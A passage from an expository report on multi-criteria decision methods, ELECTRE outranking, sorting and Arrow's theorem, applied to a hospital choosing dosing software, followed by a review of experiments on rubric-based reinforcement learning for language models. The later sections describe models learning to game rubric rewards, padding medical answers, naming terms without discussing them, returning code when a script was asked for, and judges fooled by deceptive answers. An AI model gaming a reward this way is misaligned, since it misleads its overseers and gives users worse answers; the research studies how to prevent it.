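P gets opposite verdicts because it is incomparable with both profiles. It doesn't outrank even the lower profile, and the upper profile doesn't outrank it. A wide gap between the classes the two rules assign is a useful warning that a candidate's scores conflict badly, but a hospital that used only the generous rule would put its most dangerous release in the best class.

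The lower profile has a safety score of 50, but a release can score lower on safety and still count as usable. R would count as usable even with a safety score of 45, because a 5-point shortfall is within the indifference threshold. A release with 37 for safety and at least 50 on everything else would also count as usable, with a credibility of 0.68. To enforce a minimum safety score of 50, the hospital has to check it separately or set the safety thresholds for that boundary close to zero.

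*ELECTRE-Score* (Figueira, Greco and Roy, 2019) uses profiles to give each candidate a range of scores. The lower end is the score of the highest-scoring reference set that the candidate is preferred to, and the upper end is the score of the lowest-scoring reference set that is preferred to the candidate. If the hospital added profiles with 0 and 100 on every criterion, Q and S would each get a range of 50 to 80, while P would get 0 to 100. R, taken at its midpoint, would also get 50 to 80, although the hospital knows much less about it than about S. A wide range therefore shows that criteria conflict, but a narrow one doesn't show that the evidence is good.

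### Separate measures of doubt

Another variant, Soft ELECTRE TRI, keeps a separate index of uncertainty for each criterion. Dezert, Bouchard and Buguet, in *Multi-Criteria Information Fusion for Storm Prediction Based on Belief Functions*, used it to sort 21,592 areas of a weather map into five levels of storm risk, from low to extreme, on five criteria such as rainfall and instability of the air. The method has four steps:

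1. For each criterion, it divides a total of 1 between support for the claim that the candidate is at least as good as a profile, opposition to it, and uncertainty.
2. It combines the criteria by importance, which gives an overall support and an overall opposition. The probability that the claim is true then lies somewhere between the support and 1 minus the opposition. It does the same for the reverse claim.
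3. It treats every value within each interval as equally likely and calculates the chance that the claim is more probable than its reverse.
4. It uses these chances to calculate the probability that the candidate belongs in each class, along with the probability that no coherent assignment exists.

For example, if support for a claim is 0.4 and opposition is 0.2, its probability is between 0.4 and 0.8. If the reverse claim has a probability between 0.3 and 0.5, the chance that the first claim is more probable is about 94%.

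This avoids both the cut-off and the choice between a cautious and a generous rule. But the method calculates each criterion's uncertainty from the gap between two scores, so it would treat R's 58 the same way whether or not the tests were complete. The hospital could replace that index with a measure of how incomplete the tests are, but the third step would still lose much of the information. An interval from 0 to 1 and an interval from 0.45 to 0.55 both give a 50% chance against a reverse claim with a probability of exactly 0.5.

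Greco and Słowiński (2024), in *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria decision aiding*, report words instead of probabilities. They start with several perspectives, each with a central set of weights and a range of variation around it. Within a perspective, the claim that one candidate is at least as good as another is true if it holds for all the weights, false if it holds for none, and unknown otherwise. (The earlier idea of necessary preference corresponds to "true" here.) Combining the perspectives gives seven possible results:

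| Results in the separate perspectives | Overall result |
|---|---|
| All true | True |
| Some true, the rest unknown | Sometimes true |
| All unknown | Unknown |
| Some true, the rest false | Contradictory |
| Some true, some false, some unknown | Fully contradictory |
| Some false, the rest unknown | Sometimes false |
| All false | False |

This separates disagreement from indecision. With a weighted sum, S beats Q when the safety weight is above one third. If the pharmacists want a safety weight between 0.4 and 0.5 and the finance office wants one between 0.2 and 0.3, the claim that S is at least as good as Q is contradictory, and the two groups have to settle their dispute. If both would accept anything from 0.3 to 0.4, the claim is unknown, and they have to decide which weight they want.

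Greco and Słowiński apply the approach to outranking as well as to weighted sums, and the hospital could describe its test results in the same terms. Over the whole range of R's safety, "S outranks Q" is true, "R outranks S" is false and "R outranks Q" is unknown. "False" here means only that the claim lacks enough support or faces too strong an objection, not that S is better than R.

To produce a ranking, however, Greco and Słowiński turn the words back into numbers. A candidate gains points for claims in its favour and loses points for claims against it, while unknown and contradictory claims don't affect the score. In their example, a dean compares five students' grades, and the final scores are 6, 1, 0, −1 and −6. Equal weights favour one of the students with 0 and −1, and a heavy emphasis on science favours the other. Their relation is therefore fully contradictory, but the ranking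 still puts one above the other.

### Choosing the thresholds

One objection to ELECTRE III is that somebody has to choose all its parameters. With four criteria, it can require 17 numbers (4 weights, 12 thresholds and a cut-off), while a weighted sum requires 4.

Bouyssou replies that looking for the "true" values makes little sense, because the decision maker is often a remote body, such as a state or a company, with only partly formed preferences. He treats the method as a convention that helps people structure their preferences, and expects analysts to try many plausible values before recommending anything. Figueira, Greco and colleagues (2010), in *Electre Methods*, likewise see no need to assume that preferences are complete and stable before the analysis begins.

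Bouyssou also explains how to find plausible values by asking about imaginary candidates. To set the veto threshold on safety, the hospital could compare a release with a safety score of 90 with one that scores only 20 on safety but is better on everything else. If the reviewers refuse to call the second release at least as good, the analyst raises its safety score until they accept. If they accept at 56, the gap is 34 points, so a threshold of 35 is reasonable. The analyst should then repeat the question at other levels. A 35-point gap below 100 leaves a release at 65, but the same gap below 80 leaves it at 45, which the hospital would never accept, so the threshold has to vary with the score.

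The exact weights often matter less than they seem to. In ELECTRE I, where each criterion either supports a claim fully or not at all, the weights only determine which groups of criteria can carry a claim. At a cut-off of 0.65, a claim passes only if it is supported by safety together with either accuracy or both of the other criteria. Weights of 0.45, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.15 lead to the same rule, so they would give the same results as the hospital's 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

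Trying other values answers the objection well only if the conclusions hold. S's win over Q is rather fragile. At a cut-off of 0.6, each outranks the other, so the method treats them as equally good. Above 0.7, neither outranks the other, so they are incomparable. With the cut-off at 0.65 and the other settings unchanged, S needs a preference threshold of at least about 13.6, because a smaller one removes too much of its partial support. An analyst who wanted S to win could easily choose settings that made it win, so the hospital should agree on the thresholds, as well as the weights, before anyone sees the scores.

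The thresholds also have to allow for imprecise measurement. If both safety scores came from tests as noisy as R's, with a standard uncertainty of 6.6, a difference of 5 points would mean very little and the hospital should consider a larger indifference threshold. But a criterion's thresholds are the same for every candidate, so they can't account for R's tests being less complete than S's. The calculation therefore has to cover R's whole range.

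The hospital's case also has fewer criteria than the ones these methods suit best. Figueira, Greco and colleagues recommend them for problems with more than five criteria and up to twelve or thirteen. *ELECTRE-Score* concedes that a value function works better if all the criteria are quantitative, the data are precise and the decision maker accepts compensation throughout.

### Cycles and the effect of new candidates

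Outranking isn't transitive. Suppose three releases have the same scores except on safety, where they score 50, 60 and 70. The release with 50 counts as at least as good as the one with 60, and the one with 60 as at least as good as the one with 70, each with a credibility of 0.8. But the release with 50 doesn't count as at least as good as the one with 70, because the credibility of that claim is only 0.6. This is fairly natural, since several negligible differences can add up to a serious one.

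Cycles are harder to defend. Consider three more releases:

| Release | Safety | Accuracy | Clarity | Affordability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 82 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| U | 73 | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| V | 64 | 90 | 70 | 70 |

T outranks U with a credibility of 0.7, U outranks V with 0.7, and V outranks T with 0.6. The reverse claims have credibilities of only 0.54, 0.54 and 0.4. At a cut-off of 0.6, each release therefore outranks one rival and is outranked by the other, so none is best.

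Kadziński and colleagues describe two ways to deal with a cycle. The first treats all its members as equally good, which is odd here because the method has a clear preference in every pair. The second deletes the least credible claim, which here is that V outranks T. Raising the cut-off to 0.65 has the same effect. T then outranks U, U outranks V, and T and V are incomparable.

Even with the cycle broken, adding an option can return a rejected one to the shortlist. Suppose the hospital keeps the cut-off of 0.65 and has only U and V to choose from. U outranks V, so the shortlist is U alone. If T is then added, it outranks U, and U drops off the shortlist. T does not outrank V, so V goes back on. The shortlist is now T and V, although neither U nor V has changed and U still outranks V.

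Adding T doesn't alter the credibility of any claim about U and V. The change comes from the step that turns pairwise results into a shortlist, but it still matters because the hospital buys from the shortlist. Figueira and colleagues, in proposing ELECTRE-Score, admit that intransitivity may be "quite frequent" and think it almost impossible to avoid either intransitivity or dependence on the other candidates. Sorting into classes avoids this dependence if the profiles are fixed, because it compares each release only with the profiles. A weighted sum avoids both problems, provided nobody rescales the scores when the list of candidates changes.

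### Arrow's theorem for criteria

These problems are related to a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Bouyssou notes that researchers have studied the connection with outranking in depth. To apply the theorem to the hospital's problem, treat each criterion as a voter who ranks the candidates. With at least three candidates, suppose that:

- any combination of rankings on the criteria can occur
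- a candidate that is better on every criterion ranks higher overall
- the overall order of two candidates depends only on how each criterion orders those two, so that neither the size of a lead nor any other candidate makes a difference
- the result ranks every pair of candidates, allowing ties, and is transitive.

Arrow proved that one criterion must then be a dictator: a candidate that is better than another on that criterion ranks above it overall, however the two compare on the other criteria. This is close to Fishburn's result that a complete and consistent non-compensatory ranking must be a priority order.

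The theorem is less worrying for criteria than for voters. A dictatorial criterion wrongs nobody, and some decision makers may want one. It is also hard to compare how strongly two voters feel, but the hospital can work out how much of one criterion it would trade for another. The hospital can therefore drop the requirement to ignore the size of a lead, as the weighted sum does.

Each family of methods avoids the conclusion, or accepts it, in its own way.

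| Method | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Priority order | Nothing, so it has a dictator |
| Weighted sum | Ignoring the size of a lead |
| Majority voting between pairs | Transitivity |
| Dominance | Ranking every pair |
| Pairwise outranking in ELECTRE | Ranking every pair, transitivity and, through its thresholds, ignoring the size of a lead |
| Rankings and shortlists from ELECTRE | Also ignoring the other candidates |

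Leaving some pairs unranked would not help much on its own. If the other premises hold and the result must be transitive, a group of criteria replaces the dictator. A candidate ranks above another if it is better on every criterion in the group, and it cannot rank above the other if it is worse on any of them. Under dominance, the group includes every criterion. A method that settles more pairs than dominance without letting a few criteria decide in this way has to give up something else, and ELECTRE gives up transitivity.

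### Credibility as a number

Credibility merges support and objection into a single number, so it can hide the same things as a composite score. The claim that R is at least as good as S has a credibility of 0.225 because it has substantial support but also a strong objection against it. A claim with a concordance of 0.225 and no objection would have the same credibility. The hospital should therefore keep the concordance and discordance columns next to the credibility column.

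The credibility of 0.7 for S against Q is a share of votes, and new tests could leave it unchanged. Credibility doesn't measure the probability that a claim is true. R's uncertainty appears in the table only because the calculation was repeated for different safety scores.

But credibility preserves more information than a weighted sum. Each pair of options has two credibility values, one for each direction, so a tie (both claims hold) can be distinguished from incomparability (neither does). A full veto on any criterion sets the credibility to 0 however much support the others give, so P can't make up for its 40-point shortfall against Q by becoming cheaper.

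Partial objections are less reliable, because they have no effect until the discordance exceeds the concordance. When R competes with S, safety affects the result only by lowering the concordance until the shortfall passes 27 points. The effect is more extreme for a criterion with little weight. Suppose affordability also had a veto threshold of 35. A release that was as good as its rival on everything else would have a concordance of 0.9. The veto would have no effect until the release was 33 points behind on affordability, and then the credibility would fall from 0.9 to 0 over the next 2 points.

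Kadziński and colleagues describe a simpler formula that multiplies the concordance by 1 − D for every objection, however weak. It lowers the credibility of R against S from 0.225 to 0.09 and of Q against S from 0.6 to 0.45, but changes none of the hospital's verdicts. They also describe a "counter-veto", which weakens an objection when the candidate has a very large lead on another criterion. If R's 35-point lead on clarity triggered a counter-veto, its credibility against S would rise from 0.225 to about 0.29. A counter-veto restores some compensation between criteria, but it can't raise a credibility that a full veto has reduced to 0.

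### Outranking as a target

No published experiment seems to test how reliable outranking rules remain when people or machines optimise candidates against them. Researchers have built outranking relations into evolutionary algorithms, which search for good candidates by repeatedly varying and selecting them, but using a rule to guide a search doesn't test whether the winners are as good as the rule rates them.

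On the hospital's figures, the rule gives P's maker a reason to improve safety. Improving clarity, the trick that worked best against the weighted sum, can't make P outrank Q, because the three lighter criteria already give P all the support they can. The maker would have to raise P's safety from 30 to at least 56.25, which takes 105 units of effort at 4 units a point.

Other ways of gaming the comparison become cheaper. Q's maker can stop S from outranking Q by raising Q's clarity from 60 to 63, which costs 1.5 units. The credibility of S outranking Q is then only 0.64, and the two are incomparable. S's maker can lower safety from 90 to 84, saving 24 units, and S will still outrank the original Q. A small change near a threshold or the cut-off can therefore matter much more than a large change elsewhere, which may have no effect.

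A vendor can also gain by entering more releases. V loses to U when they are the only two candidates. If V's maker also enters T, which outranks U, the shortlist contains only its own products. Sorting the releases against fixed profiles would prevent this, because adding T would not change the class of U or V. Vendors would then aim to meet the profiles, as they do with any pass mark.

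## Experiments that change how criteria are combined

Outranking may be untested as a training target, but researchers have tested simpler aggregation rules this way. They train the same language model several times, changing how the reward combines the criteria, and compare the answers.

### Training a language model on a rubric

Rubric-based training is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earn a high reward. One round has four steps:

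1. The model writes several answers to the same request, often eight.
2. A second model, the judge, reads each answer and marks every criterion in the rubric as met or not met.
3. An aggregation rule turns the marks into a single reward. The usual rule is a weighted sum of the criteria met, divided by the total weight.
4. The training program compares each reward with the average for that request. It then adjusts the model so that answers like the above-average ones become more likely and the others less likely.

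With 64 requests per round and eight answers to each, 300 rounds produce about 150,000 answers. If answers that skip a hard criterion and meet three easy ones tend to score above average, training produces more of them, so the model can come to exploit the rule without planning to. A vendor that puts all its effort into clarity does the same thing deliberately.

Step 4 uses only the differences in reward between answers to the same request, so the model learns nothing from a request if all eight answers earn the same reward. A strict rule that gives nearly every answer a zero can therefore train the model poorly, even if the rule is a sound standard.

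### One set of medical criteria under several rules

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) is the most direct test of the aggregation rule. It trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, to answer medical questions, using rubrics that typically had 20 to 30 criteria. It then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria for judging the replies. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each conversation, the same kind as in the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that practising doctors wrote and that the training never used, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text.

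The researchers tried three alternatives to the weighted sum, all built from the same criteria:

- Grouping sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as emergency advice and further tests. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group.
- A holistic score comes from a judge that reads the whole rubric and rates the answer from 1 to 10.
- ProRubric, the researchers' own method, uses the same groups but has a language model rewrite each one as a short description with a failure clause. The clause names something that makes the group fail whatever else the answer contains, such as delaying urgent care.

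| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria weighted more | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Grouping, criteria unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Holistic score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The figures for trained models are averages of three runs. Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. Answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case. The ProRubric model's reply was about half as long and met both. Length alone doesn't explain the drop in appropriateness, because halving the limit made answers 42% shorter and hardly changed their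 appropriateness.

The researchers also looked for the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how much each reward changed, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouping | Holistic score | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
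| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer can score higher after losing its most important advice and gaining one medical term. The other rules give much less credit for the extra term, but none of them deducts much for the missing advice. One likely reason is that many of the original answers had already failed the group of criteria that included the advice, so they had no points there to lose. The other rules seem to help mainly by rewarding padding less.

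Grouping criteria increases the incentive to improve on the hard ones. Suppose a group has three criteria with equal weights, and the model meets two easy ones 90% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time, independently. Under a weighted sum, one more percentage point on any of them adds the same reward. Under grouping, the reward it adds is proportional to the chance of meeting the other two criteria. That chance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the hard criterion and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for an easy one, so a point on the hard criterion adds 4.5 times as much reward. This may still not be enough to make the model focus on the hard criterion if it is ten times harder to improve.

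### Limits of the alternatives

Every model in the table that went through reinforcement learning gives less appropriate answers than the untrained one. The same is true of the version with 8 billion parameters, where the untrained model scores 62.5 and the models trained with the weighted sum, ProRubric and the holistic score get 29.5, 45.8 and 47.6. The untrained model's short, cautious answers meet few of the detailed criteria, but a hospital that cared mostly about the doctors' criteria would do better to use the untrained model.

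ProRubric falls short partly because it adds up the groups' scores. In one example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric sorts the 32 criteria into four groups with weights of 59 (emergency advice), 118, 36 and 20. An answer that never sends the user to hospital can still earn 174 of the 233 points, or 75% of the reward. P has the same problem with single criteria. The emergency group also fails if the answer omits advice about not eating or drinking, so the rule treats that omission exactly like a failure to recommend urgent care.

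Strictness doesn't seem to explain the improvement either. A version of ProRubric that gives partial credit for each group scores 36.3 for appropriateness, about the same as the strict version. Putting all the criteria into one group gives 36.9, but coverage drops to 33.5. About two thirds of the requests then produce eight identical rewards, so the model learns nothing from them. The researchers don't claim that strict conjunction is better. In all the successful rules, no criterion earns a separate reward.

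The holistic score does nearly as well as ProRubric in medicine and needs no grouping or rewriting. However, the judge decides how to trade off the criteria and doesn't have to state the trade-off, a behavior that TradeoffBench measured. The holistic score also did less well on science questions, where the criteria require things like a particular derivation. There, it and simple grouping each recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric.

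The damage from the weighted sum also varies by subject. The researchers scored 200 answers in each of four fields on the same general criteria, such as addressing the main request first and leaving out useless material.

| Field | Change after training on the weighted sum | Change after training on ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
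| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The researchers can't fully explain why writing improved. Whatever the reason, a weighted sum doesn't always make answers worse.

The test of different weights was also mild. The researchers tripled the weight of the critical criteria (13.5% of the total number), set formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and made needless tests count against an answer. If the original weights were equal, a rubric of 30 would have about four critical criteria, each carrying roughly 9% of the weight. To act as vetoes in a ranking, the four would each need more than 20%. The result rules out a modest adjustment, but Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem leaves open whether more extreme weights would work.

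Another control penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour. A strong penalty raised the weighted sum's appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage was only 28.4, so the model had learned very little. A weaker penalty left the weighted sum's appropriateness at 27.9. With the same weaker penalty, ProRubric scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, which may be a better compromise than ProRubric without a penalty.

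### Missing criteria and unmet prerequisites

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had already reported a similar reversal in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, they found that judges with a rubric preferred the trained model and judges without one preferred the original. Most of the gains came on criteria that check whether an answer is complete or mentions a particular point. They blamed rubrics that leave out important kinds of failure. If that were the whole explanation, a new aggregation rule should not help much, because no rule can act on a criterion missing from the rubric.

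The medical study tested this explanation by adding one criterion to every rubric. The criterion required the model to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit its answer to the person asking.

| Rule | Appropriateness, original rubric | Appropriateness, with the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Holistic score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

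Adding the criterion to the weighted sum gains 8.2 points, almost as much as the 8.9 from grouping the original criteria, and it also helps under the other two rules. Mahmoud and colleagues appear to be right about one cause of the problem, and the aggregation rule is another. Neither change is enough, since the best combination is still 10 points below the untrained model.

The test probably makes the missing-criterion explanation look stronger than it is. The new criterion measures nearly the same thing as the doctors' criteria, so adding it comes close to training on the test. It also carries between a sixth and a third of the total weight, depending on the number of groups. An ordinary criterion in a rubric of 30 would have had far less influence.

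Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a third explanation in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*. They point out that a weighted sum gives credit for a criterion even when the answer has not met that criterion's prerequisites. For example, an answer might explain how to prepare for a scan without recommending the scan. Their method records which criteria depend on which others and withholds credit when a prerequisite is missing.

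Prerequisites are more precise than grouping because they run in one direction. Advice on preparing for a scan is worth little without the recommendation, but the recommendation is useful without the advice. Grouping would cancel both whenever either was missing, as it does with the advice about eating and drinking. However, somebody has to annotate the dependencies for every rubric, which grouping avoids. The medical study didn't compare the two methods, so it doesn't show whether the extra precision is worth the work.

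### Rewards with a gate

In the medical study, a single failure cancels the whole reward only in the version of ProRubric that puts all the criteria into one group. Two other training methods keep a weighted sum but multiply it by zero after certain failures.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer questions about images, using rubrics that divide criteria into essential and additional. An answer gets no reward if it scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more essential criteria. Otherwise, its reward is the weighted sum of its scores.

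Whether an answer passes this gate depends on the other answers, so the gate is not a fixed minimum. Before applying it, the method rescales the scores on each criterion within the group of eight, to spread out scores that are close together. Suppose the threshold for a good score is 0.5 and all eight answers score between 0.1 and 0.4 on an essential criterion. Rescaling raises the best of them to 0.5, which counts as partly meeting the criterion. An answer that scores 0.95 on two essential criteria gets 0.5 on each if the other seven do better, and then earns nothing. Scoring answers relative to each other gives the model differences to learn from, but it would be a strange way to certify dosing software, because a product's result would depend on which others were tested with it.

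Yu and colleagues' method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average across 15 benchmarks than training that checks only the final answer, with each of three training sets. Their ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, vary how the judge checks the criteria, so they don't show how much the gate contributed.

*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating a veto. Its method adds criteria during training. In each round, a judge compares the model's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer by GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, and looks for criteria that the model met by a trick. In one case, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, but the rubric required only that the output be a script, and the model returned Python code. CARE added a criterion that the script must be for a broadcast and not a program. Violating such a criterion sets the whole reward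 to zero.

The ablations used Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a model with 7 billion parameters. Arena-Hard tests how well a model answers difficult open-ended requests, and the other two benchmarks test how well it follows instructions.

| Reward | Arena-Hard | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| New criteria included in the average | 3.4 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| New criteria as vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
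| New criteria as vetoes, no reference answer | 4.4 | 77.4 | 59.3 |
| Full method | 10.7 | 83.9 | 68.5 |

Vetoes did better than averaging on all three benchmarks, but only by about 1 or 2 points. The comparison is less controlled than the one in medicine. CARE generates new criteria in response to what the model does, so the two runs probably ended up with different criteria.

When the judge had no reference answer, the vetoes did worse than the original rubric on InfoBench and FollowBench. The judge was then much less reliable at spotting tricks, and human reviewers agreed with 67.1% of its decisions, compared with 99.1% when it had the reference. Averaging dilutes a mistake on one criterion, but a veto lets that mistake cancel the reward for a good answer. This is a strong reason to check how often the judge applies a criterion correctly before making it a veto.

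The second part of the full method turns differences in quality between the two answers into sharper criteria with no veto attached. On its own, that part scored 9.3 on Arena-Hard, compared with 5.3 for vetoes. Better criteria can evidently matter more than a better rule for combining them, which fits Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation.

### Filtering a few candidates before scoring them

*Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (Ramesh and Huang, 2026) uses a procedure much like the hospital's, a floor followed by a weighted sum, to choose between finished answers. Models wrote eight programs for each coding task, or twelve plans for each robot task. For code, hard checks remove any program that doesn't parse, import or run on a sample input. The system then scores the remaining programs on softer factors, such as test results, complexity and a judge's opinion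 of the code, and picks the one with the highest total.

They tested this on 25 tasks from CWEval, which requires code to be both correct and secure, and on 150 programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The CWEval score is correctness multiplied by security. The LiveCodeBench score is the share of hidden tests passed.

| Benchmark and model | First answer | Filter, then weights set for each task | Filter, then equal weights | Filter, then weights fitted to data |
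|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.762 | 0.775 | 0.785 | 0.782 |
| CWEval, Qwen3-Coder | 0.630 | 0.750 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| CWEval, Codestral | 0.662 | 0.757 | 0.775 | 0.795 |
| CWEval, DeepSeek-Coder | 0.529 | 0.639 | 0.652 | 0.679 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.481 | 0.656 | 0.643 | 0.665 |
| LiveCodeBench, Codestral | 0.380 | 0.587 | 0.568 | 0.573 |

Selection improved on the first answer in every row, mostly by a wide margin. Having a separate language model set the weights for each task added no measurable benefit. Equal weights did better for three of the four models on CWEval and nearly as well elsewhere. On LiveCodeBench, using only the test results did better still, with 0.676 and 0.601. Ramesh and Huang explain that programs that pass the hard checks have very similar soft scores, so new weights rarely change the winner. The hospital can't assume this, because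 Q and S both pass the floor and a small change in the safety weight reverses their order.

They credit the gain to combining hard checks with comparison between candidates. That is plausible, but none of their variants applies the full soft score to all eight programs. The two that compare all eight without hard checks use only the judges' opinions or the model's own confidence, so it remains unclear how much the hard checks contribute. The soft score is a weighted sum of logarithms, so it ranks programs as a weighted geometric mean would. A program that doesn't run passes no tests, and the system replaces that zero with 0.001, whose logarithm is −6.9. That penalty would usually keep the program from being chosen even without a hard check.

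On CWEval, the test results in the soft score come from the same test suites that determine the final figure. Selection therefore relies partly on the tests used for grading, so a programmer without those tests should expect a smaller gain.

If every candidate fails a hard check, the system abstains. This is the right response, but Ramesh and Huang count each abstention as perfectly safe. For Qwen3-Coder, the safety score rose from 0.66 to 0.94 while the system abstained on 16% of tasks. Up to 0.16 of that 0.28 gain could come from counting abstentions as safe. The combined figures in the table don't have this problem, because an abstention scores zero for correctness.

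The printed formula for the soft score contains a mistake. It is

S = Σ w log p − Σ λ log c,

where each p is an ordinary soft score with weight w, and each c measures how well the candidate meets a safety condition, from near 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance. The second sum is supposed to penalise violations. But log c is negative when c is below 1, so subtracting it raises the score. With λ = 1, a candidate with c = 0.1 gains 2.3 points and a fully safe one gains nothing. The sign should be a plus. The software itself may be correct, because in one robot task the term made the system choose the safer plan. In the coding tasks, removing the term didn't change the results.

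Choosing among eight candidates also puts much less pressure on a rule than training does. At a false-pass rate of 1%, there is about an 8% chance that at least one of eight bad candidates passes, whereas about 1,500 of 150,000 would pass. Selection also leaves the generating model unchanged, while training makes it produce more outputs like those that passed.

One result from the medical study suggests that the amount of optimisation pressure matters. Besides using reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model to imitate answers that were each the best of six by rubric score. This raised appropriateness from the untrained model's 54.1 to 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric, but accuracy on medical exam questions fell by 5.7 points. The quality of the imitated answers may explain much of the gain in appropriateness. Still, picking the best of six answers by rubric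 score did not visibly harm appropriateness, whereas optimising a weighted sum for 300 rounds harmed it greatly.

### Errors by the judges

Language models, not doctors, gave the scores in the medical study. The main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agrees with doctors nearly as well as they agree with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it scores 0.62 and the average doctor scores 0.65. The gap is wider on the criteria for complex responses, where the scores are 0.45 and 0.57. The researchers also had two other models score how appropriate the answers were.

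| Reward | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna | Doubao-lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 33.7 | 78.0 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 14.4 | 69.8 |
| Grouping | 34.9 | 22.4 | 73.9 |
| Holistic score | 36.7 | 21.6 | 77.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 20.3 | 75.9 |

All three judges rank the untrained model first and the weighted sum last, though Doubao-lite rates the untrained model and the holistic score almost equally and puts the partial-credit version of ProRubric slightly ahead, at 78.7. The judges disagree about which alternative is best. The results are therefore fairly solid evidence against the weighted sum in medicine, but not for ProRubric over simpler alternatives. When the judges compared pairs of answers without a rubric, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model to ProRubric in 80% of the pairs with a clear winner, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in only 33%.

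Doubao-lite belongs to the same family as the judge that supplied the training rewards. Before the model was trained, Doubao-lite passed its answer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it on 27.5% of the doctors' criteria. After training on the weighted sum, this happened on 44% to 46% of them. Training had moved the model towards answers that this family of judges overrates, so a judge's error rate on ordinary answers can be a poor guide to its error rate on the trained model's answers.

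Yu and colleagues found that their judge agrees with a vote among stronger models on 95.0% of criteria. Their rubrics have about three criteria each, and the judge matches the vote on every criterion for 87.3% of answers. With 30 criteria and independent errors, a judge with the same accuracy per criterion would mark every criterion correctly for only 21% of answers.

Training can still tolerate a fairly cheap, error-prone judge. With this judge, which is smaller than the models it learned from, the average benchmark score rose from 73.5 to as much as 78.2, although the researchers reported the best checkpoint on those same benchmarks, which inflates the result a little. In the medical study, every rule used marks from the same lightweight judge, Doubao-mini, and the better rules still recovered about 10 points. Random errors do limited damage because they don't favour any particular kind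 of answer, whereas a consistent error does more because the model can learn to produce whatever triggers it.

Average accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two. Yu and colleagues also wrote answers designed to win credit they didn't deserve, and their judge wrongly passed 18.0% of the criteria it should have failed. When they gave it the correct answers, its accuracy on ordinary responses barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.6%, but the share of wrongly passed criteria on the deceptive answers rose to 22.4%. Anyone choosing a judge for training should therefore test it on deliberately bad answers and measure false passes separately.

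## From separate verdicts to one decision

The hospital still installs only one piece of software, however carefully it separates its vetoes, preferences and doubts. A critic can therefore argue that the separation was an illusion.

### The case for a hidden score

The argument goes like this:

1. The hospital has to decide. Doing nothing keeps the old software, which is also a decision.
2. If its decisions are consistent, they form a ranking that is complete (for any two candidates, one is better or they tie) and transitive.
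3. Anyone can write such a ranking of finitely many candidates as a score.
4. So the hospital was following a score all along, and it might as well admit this and use the score openly.

Scores can represent any ranking of finitely many candidates, as claimed. To prove this, we can give each candidate one point for every candidate, including itself, that it is at least as good as. If S is better than Q, then S is also at least as good as everything Q matches or beats, so it gets all of Q's points. It also gets a point for itself, which Q doesn't get. Under a priority order that puts safety first, with R's safety at 58, S, Q, R and P score 4, 3, 2 and 1. Scores can also represent a veto, because the releases that fail it can share the lowest score.

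The claim can fail when there are infinitely many possible candidates. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no score can reproduce a priority order over two continuous criteria. Suppose safety and accuracy can each take any real value from 0 to 100, and accuracy only breaks ties on safety. If a score existed, then at each level of safety a release with an accuracy of 100 would score higher than one with an accuracy of 0, so there would be an interval between their two scores. Intervals for different levels of safety can't overlap, because every release with a safety of 70.1 outranks every release with a safety of 70. Each interval contains at least one fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers), so each level of safety would need a different fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 100 than there are fractions, so no such score can exist.

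This seldom matters in practice because nobody records unlimited decimals. If the reviewers use whole numbers from 0 to 100, then

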